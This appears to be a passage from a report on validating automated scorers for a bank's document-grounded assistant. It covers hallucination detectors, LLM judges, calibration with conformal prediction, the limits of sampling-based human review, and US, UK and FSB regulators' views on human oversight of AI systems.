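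Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, compared answers with their source documents, as groundedness does. He set the threshold for each embedding and NLI method to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted the faithful answers it wrongly flagged. He used the LLM judge without adjusting it. These are the results on HaluEval.

| Scorer | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
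| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% |
| One NLI model | 94% | 100% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

The judge missed a third of the hallucinations, so the rows aren't directly comparable. When Sinha relaxed the threshold for his embedding-based method until it also caught 67%, it still flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. His embedding score compares the whole answer with the document. HCAT's sentence-level version might do better, but Sinha's NLI score already works sentence by sentence and still fails. On an easier set, where he made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the combined embedding and NLI score flagged no faithful answers. A validator who tests a scorer on such crude fakes could therefore become far too confident in it.

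In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination detectors on four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on the two kinds of summary, so guessing scores 50%. HHEM, the small detector behind Eval Studio's hallucination evaluator, scored about 66% when it assessed whole summaries and 67% when it assessed separate claims. GPT-4o scored 77% with the best prompt. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes HHEM, so they had no obvious reason to favour GPT-4o.

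On the hardest collection, no judge exceeded 69% without examples. The best judge reached 84% when the prompt included other summaries of the same article with human labels. A bank could do the same with replies its own reviewers have labelled, though to match this set-up they would have to label several replies to the same question.

NLI scores were also weak in *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries. Their correlation with human faithfulness ratings was only 0.30 over 51 summaries, and it was weakest for unsupported claims, such as the invented refund.

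LLM judges are not always the best scorers. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on five tasks, including travel planning and code completion but not question-answering from documents. On code completion, the best existing metric had a rank correlation of 0.14 with human choices, compared with 0.07 or less for a plain LLM judge. The most consistent method chose from existing metrics and newly written judge prompts, then weighted its selections to fit fewer than 100 human ratings. With the stronger of two language models, it came first on all five tasks, but its correlations were only 0.15 to 0.38.

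Most of these judges are old by late-2026 standards. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a carefully prompted judge often performed about as well as detectors trained on labelled examples, whereas a 2024 study had found judges worse than trained detectors. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 rated the faithfulness of 50 answers only 0.02 higher on average than one human expert did and 0.06 higher than another, though a small average difference can hide large errors on single answers. In finance, *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports that leading models were competent at deciding whether a Korean answer contained a hallucination, but even they had trouble with subtle changes to financial terms.

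On this evidence, a bank that rules out judges loses accuracy and may not gain independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader, and found that the two tended to make the same mistakes. It tested only two such graders, and no embedding scores. A bank could sensibly run a judge alongside the simpler scores, keep text rules for fees and dates, and send disagreements to a person. Human labels can correct a judge's bias too, as *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) points out, so the need for calibration is no reason to prefer embeddings.

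### An answer can be grounded and false

All these scorers compare a reply with the retrieved text, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the bank raised its late fee from $30 to $35 in June but left the old agreement in the collection. A reply of "$30" matches that agreement, so its ideal groundedness score would be 1 even though the fee is wrong. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) notes that interest rates and policies change frequently in banking, so this risk is common. Eval Studio's documentation blurs the distinction between groundedness and correctness by describing groundedness as a test of whether the system produces "factually correct information".

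A correct statement can also count as a hallucination under HCAT's definition. For example, a reply might add that a payment due on a public holiday counts as on time the next day, although no retrieved passage mentions it. Annotators of the hardest of the four summary collections had a separate category, "benign", for statements that were absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. A bank may reasonably want to flag such statements anyway, because it hasn't approved them. To catch outdated documents, it has to check the effective date of every agreement in the collection, which none of the four scores takes into account.

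## Checking the scores against people and deciding what they must review

To find out whether a reviewer would accept a reply with a groundedness score of 0.83, a bank has to have people judge a sample of replies and work out how their judgments relate to the scores. Sudjianto and colleagues first convert each score into the probability that a person would approve the reply. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to produce sets of possible labels that contain the true one at a chosen average rate. If the set for a reply contains exactly one label, the bank can accept the automated verdict. Otherwise, a person reviews the reply.

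### From a score to a probability

Suppose reviewers mark several hundred of the late-fee assistant's replies "approve" or "reject". Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to these labels:

P(approve) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a + bs)</sup>)

Here s is the machine score, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. If a = −8 and b = 12, a score of 0.50 gives a 12% chance of approval, 0.75 gives 73% and 0.90 gives 94%. A reply that only just passed Eval Studio's default threshold of 0.75 would then have a 27% chance of rejection.

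If the reviewers use grades such as poor, acceptable and good, ordinal regression gives a probability for each grade. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. For example, if five replies in rising order of score are labelled reject, approve, reject, approve and approve, the second and third labels are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them and gives approval probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This flexibility is useful with thousands of labels, but with only five, a single rejection is enough to give the lowest-scoring reply a zero probability of approval. The paper gives no minimum number of labels for any of these methods.

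Calibration also cannot fix a score that misses the error. Suppose one reply gives a fee as "$30", another gives it as "$300", and both score 0.93. If reviewers approved 90% of the replies with scores near 0.93, the calibration curve gives both replies a 90% chance of approval. That is accurate for the group but doesn't help find the wrong fee. A bank would do better to add other evidence to the calibration model, such as whether the reply contains the correct amount.

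### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 0.50 clearly calls for human review, but it is less obvious whether 0.65 does. Split conformal prediction uses data to set the cut-off. It needs a second sample of labelled replies, because the curve will look too accurate on the replies used to fit it.

For each reply in the second sample, the validator calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the curve's probability for the reviewer's label. A reply with an 85% predicted chance of approval has an error of 0.15 if the reviewer approved it and 0.85 if the reviewer rejected it. The validator then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With n replies and a target coverage of 1 − α, the limit is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 replies and 90% coverage, that is the 90th smallest error.

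Suppose the 90th smallest error is 0.62. For a new reply, the validator keeps every label whose error would be 0.62 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.38. This works because a new reply that resembles the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order of errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and in that case the set contains the reviewer's label. (The paper describes the limit as a quantile, here the 0.9 quantile. Some software would interpolate between the 89th and 90th errors and set the limit slightly too low.)

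The table shows the result for three replies, along with what would happen if the limit were 0.30.

| Probability of approval | Labels kept if the limit is 0.62 | Labels kept if the limit is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | approve | approve |
| 0.20 | reject | reject |
| 0.50 | approve and reject | none |

The empty set in the last column appears when the scores separate good replies from bad ones well. A limit of 0.30 means that 90 of the 99 labelled replies had errors of 0.30 or less, so a label now needs a probability of at least 0.70 to be included in the set. A reply at 0.50 is unlike nearly everything in the sample, and neither label qualifies. Sudjianto and colleagues treat an empty set, like a set with both labels, as a sign of uncertainty and suggest further review.

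### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% is an average over all replies. If the sets contain the reviewer's label for 95% of 900 easy replies and 45% of 100 hard ones, they cover 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000, which is still 90%. The hard replies might be the answers about payment disputes, where a mistake costs the customer most. A validator can calculate a separate limit for each topic, but only if every topic has enough labelled replies.

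Coverage is also a poor guide to the error rate among replies that nobody reviews. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so it never counts as a miss. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies get both labels, the other 500 get one label each, and the overall miss rate is 10%. All 100 misses are then among the replies with one label, so the machine is wrong in 20% of the cases it decides alone. Empty sets have the opposite effect, because they always count as misses even though a person will check them. If 60 of the 1,000 replies had empty sets and the rest had one label each, only 40 of the 100 misses would be wrong automatic decisions.

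An evaluator can even reach the target without detecting any bad replies. The late-fee assistant passed 95% of its test questions. Suppose the machine score were pure noise, so that the curve gave every reply a 95% chance of approval. In a typical sample of 99, reviewers would approve about 94 replies, each with an error of 0.05, so the 90th smallest error would be 0.05. Every new reply would then get the single label "approve". Coverage would be about 95%, which is above the target, but every bad reply would pass without human review.

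Sudjianto and colleagues do recommend counting false approvals and false rejections, which would expose this failure. A stronger remedy is to calculate a separate limit from the replies that reviewers rejected, so that "reject" stays in the set for 90% of bad replies. With a useless score, every reply would then get both labels and go to a person, as it should. But finding enough bad replies is difficult. At a 5% failure rate, a bank would have to label about 2,000 replies to collect 99 rejected ones.

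Small samples can make coverage unreliable even when nothing else is wrong. The 90% is an average over the samples the bank might have drawn, and with 99 labelled replies the coverage from any one sample typically differs from that average by about three percentage points. To get 99% coverage from 99 replies, a bank would have to use the largest error as its limit, so one odd label could determine how much work the reviewers got.

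### When new replies differ from the labelled ones

These calculations assume that new replies resemble the labelled ones. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. A bank can easily break it by replacing the language model, launching a new card or rewriting its agreements. In HCAT, the labelled replies also answer questions that a language model wrote from the documents, which differ from the questions customers ask. The 90% figure might therefore hold in testing but not in the call centre.

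Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their system splits a reply into claims, scores each claim against a source and deletes the low-scoring ones. It uses conformal prediction to set the cut-off so that everything left is true in a chosen share of replies, such as 90%. HCAT instead uses conformal prediction to decide how to judge replies. Both uses depend on labelled examples, so HCAT could have similar problems, although the study did not test it.

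In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to replies from smaller open models. The share of fully true replies could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on competition maths problems. Some NLI scorers met the target with one language model, but only by deleting many true claims, and they did not consistently meet it with others.

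In another experiment, on short biographies, the team replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of fully true replies fell sharply as the false claims increased. Adding false claims to the labelled sample brought the share back up to the target, as long as the team did not underestimate how many the test contained. But this also made the cut-off stricter, which removed every claim from many more replies. An empty reply counts as true under the usual measure, much as a set with both labels counts as correct in HCAT.

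One of their results supports Sudjianto's preference for simple scorers. A small NLI model that compared each claim with the whole source matched or beat language models that rated the claims, and it used a fraction of the computing power. However, those language models were fairly small open ones, and the team gave every scorer a source that contained the answer. The team also used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label which claims were true, although it checked those labels against human ones.

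### Mistaken labels and missing results

The guarantee in conformal prediction applies to the reviewer's label, which may be wrong. If reviewers overlook the invented refund, the curve will be fitted to labels that mark such replies as acceptable, and the bank will count the resulting approvals as correct. Sudjianto says Wells Fargo employees routed complaints less accurately than a language model did. If those employees had supplied the calibration labels, the model would have looked worse than it was.

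Reviewers will also disagree about some replies. Sudjianto and colleagues recommend larger and more diverse samples of human judgment, but they do not say how many people should label each reply or how to settle disagreements. A bank could have two reviewers label the same replies separately, without seeing the machine score. If the reviewers agree on only 85% of replies, it makes little sense to require the machine to match one of them on 95%.

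The paper offers very little evidence that calibration works. One chart illustrates logistic regression and conformal prediction for groundedness, using binary labels, and others plot various scores by topic. The paper does not report how many replies were labelled, how often the machine and reviewers agreed, or what share of replies needed review. It also does not compare HCAT with an LLM judge or with a simple threshold on the raw score. A bank could learn how to run the procedure from the paper but would not know how many mistakes to expect.

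### The work left to people

In HCAT, people label the calibration samples and judge the unclear replies. They also periodically review a sample of outputs, compare their judgments with the machine scores, and adjust the thresholds if necessary.

The periodic sample probably matters most, because once the system is in use, it is the only way for reviewers to see an error that the machine confidently approved. A reply that wrongly quotes a $300 fee but scores as well as a correct one will get the single label "approve", so it will never be sent to reviewers as an unclear case. The sample must therefore include replies the machine approved. If 1% of those are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The paper does not suggest a sample size or frequency.

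The authors present the sets mainly for evaluating test replies, where a delay harms nobody. Using them to hold back live replies would be much more demanding. If customers asked 10,000 questions a day, a fifth of the replies were unclear and each unclear reply took two minutes to check, reviewers would need about 67 hours a day, and the customers whose replies were held back would have to wait.

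In the 2023 *Fireside Chat*, Sudjianto relied on people in another way, by restricting a system's use to those who could recognise a bad answer before acting on it. This safeguard could fail with the late-fee assistant, because a call-centre employee with a customer on the line may simply read out a fluent reply.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

By 2026, some officials doubted that banks could rely so heavily on checks of this kind. In May, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to keep overall accountability. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is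 "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade and make payments, which act too often and too fast for people to check each action. A bank can more easily have someone read a written answer about a late fee, at least at modest volumes.

Jakubowski (2026) had reported similar industry concerns in February, in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*. Industry participants thought generative and agentic systems were straining traditional validation and control methods.

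Despite these doubts, the FSB still supports human oversight. In its June 2026 consultation report, it describes boards deciding how much oversight each use needs, and gives a ban on fully automated decisions in critical business areas as one possible limit. The FSB also wants all staff to learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presents the recommendations on oversight as a response to the limits of human review at scale. A Bank of Japan notice announced the FSB's final report in October.

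HCAT reduces the number of replies that people must read, but it relies on them reading those replies well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents impedes effective oversight, and that long use of AI systems erodes the skills overseers need. This is a position paper about agents, so it does not show how quickly a bank's reviewers would get worse at checking answers. A bank could measure this by slipping replies with known errors into the review queue and recording how many the reviewers catch.

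### What US examiners may ask about

The most detailed American document on these controls is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November. Its title uses the term the OCC adopted for artificial intelligence after an executive order that autumn. The framework covers some of the generative AI issues that SR 26-2 excluded.

The OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks, though it does indicate what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. The agency prepared it with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

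The framework, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them according to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank could reverse a mistake, and the volume of work. HCAT's review of unclear replies would put a human in the loop if the bank held those replies until somebody approved them. Periodic sampling is closer to having a human on the loop, provided the reviewers can suspend the assistant when they find a problem.

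In the OCC's framework, oversight may increase with the harm a failure could do, so a simple program that can start payments may need more of it than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. HCAT chooses cases for review using sets that depend on how uncertain the machine's verdict is. An uncertain verdict on a reply about branch opening hours would therefore send it to a person, while a confident but wrong verdict on a reply about the deadline for disputing a charge would not. A bank could combine the two approaches by having a person approve every reply about disputes and using HCAT's sets for the rest.
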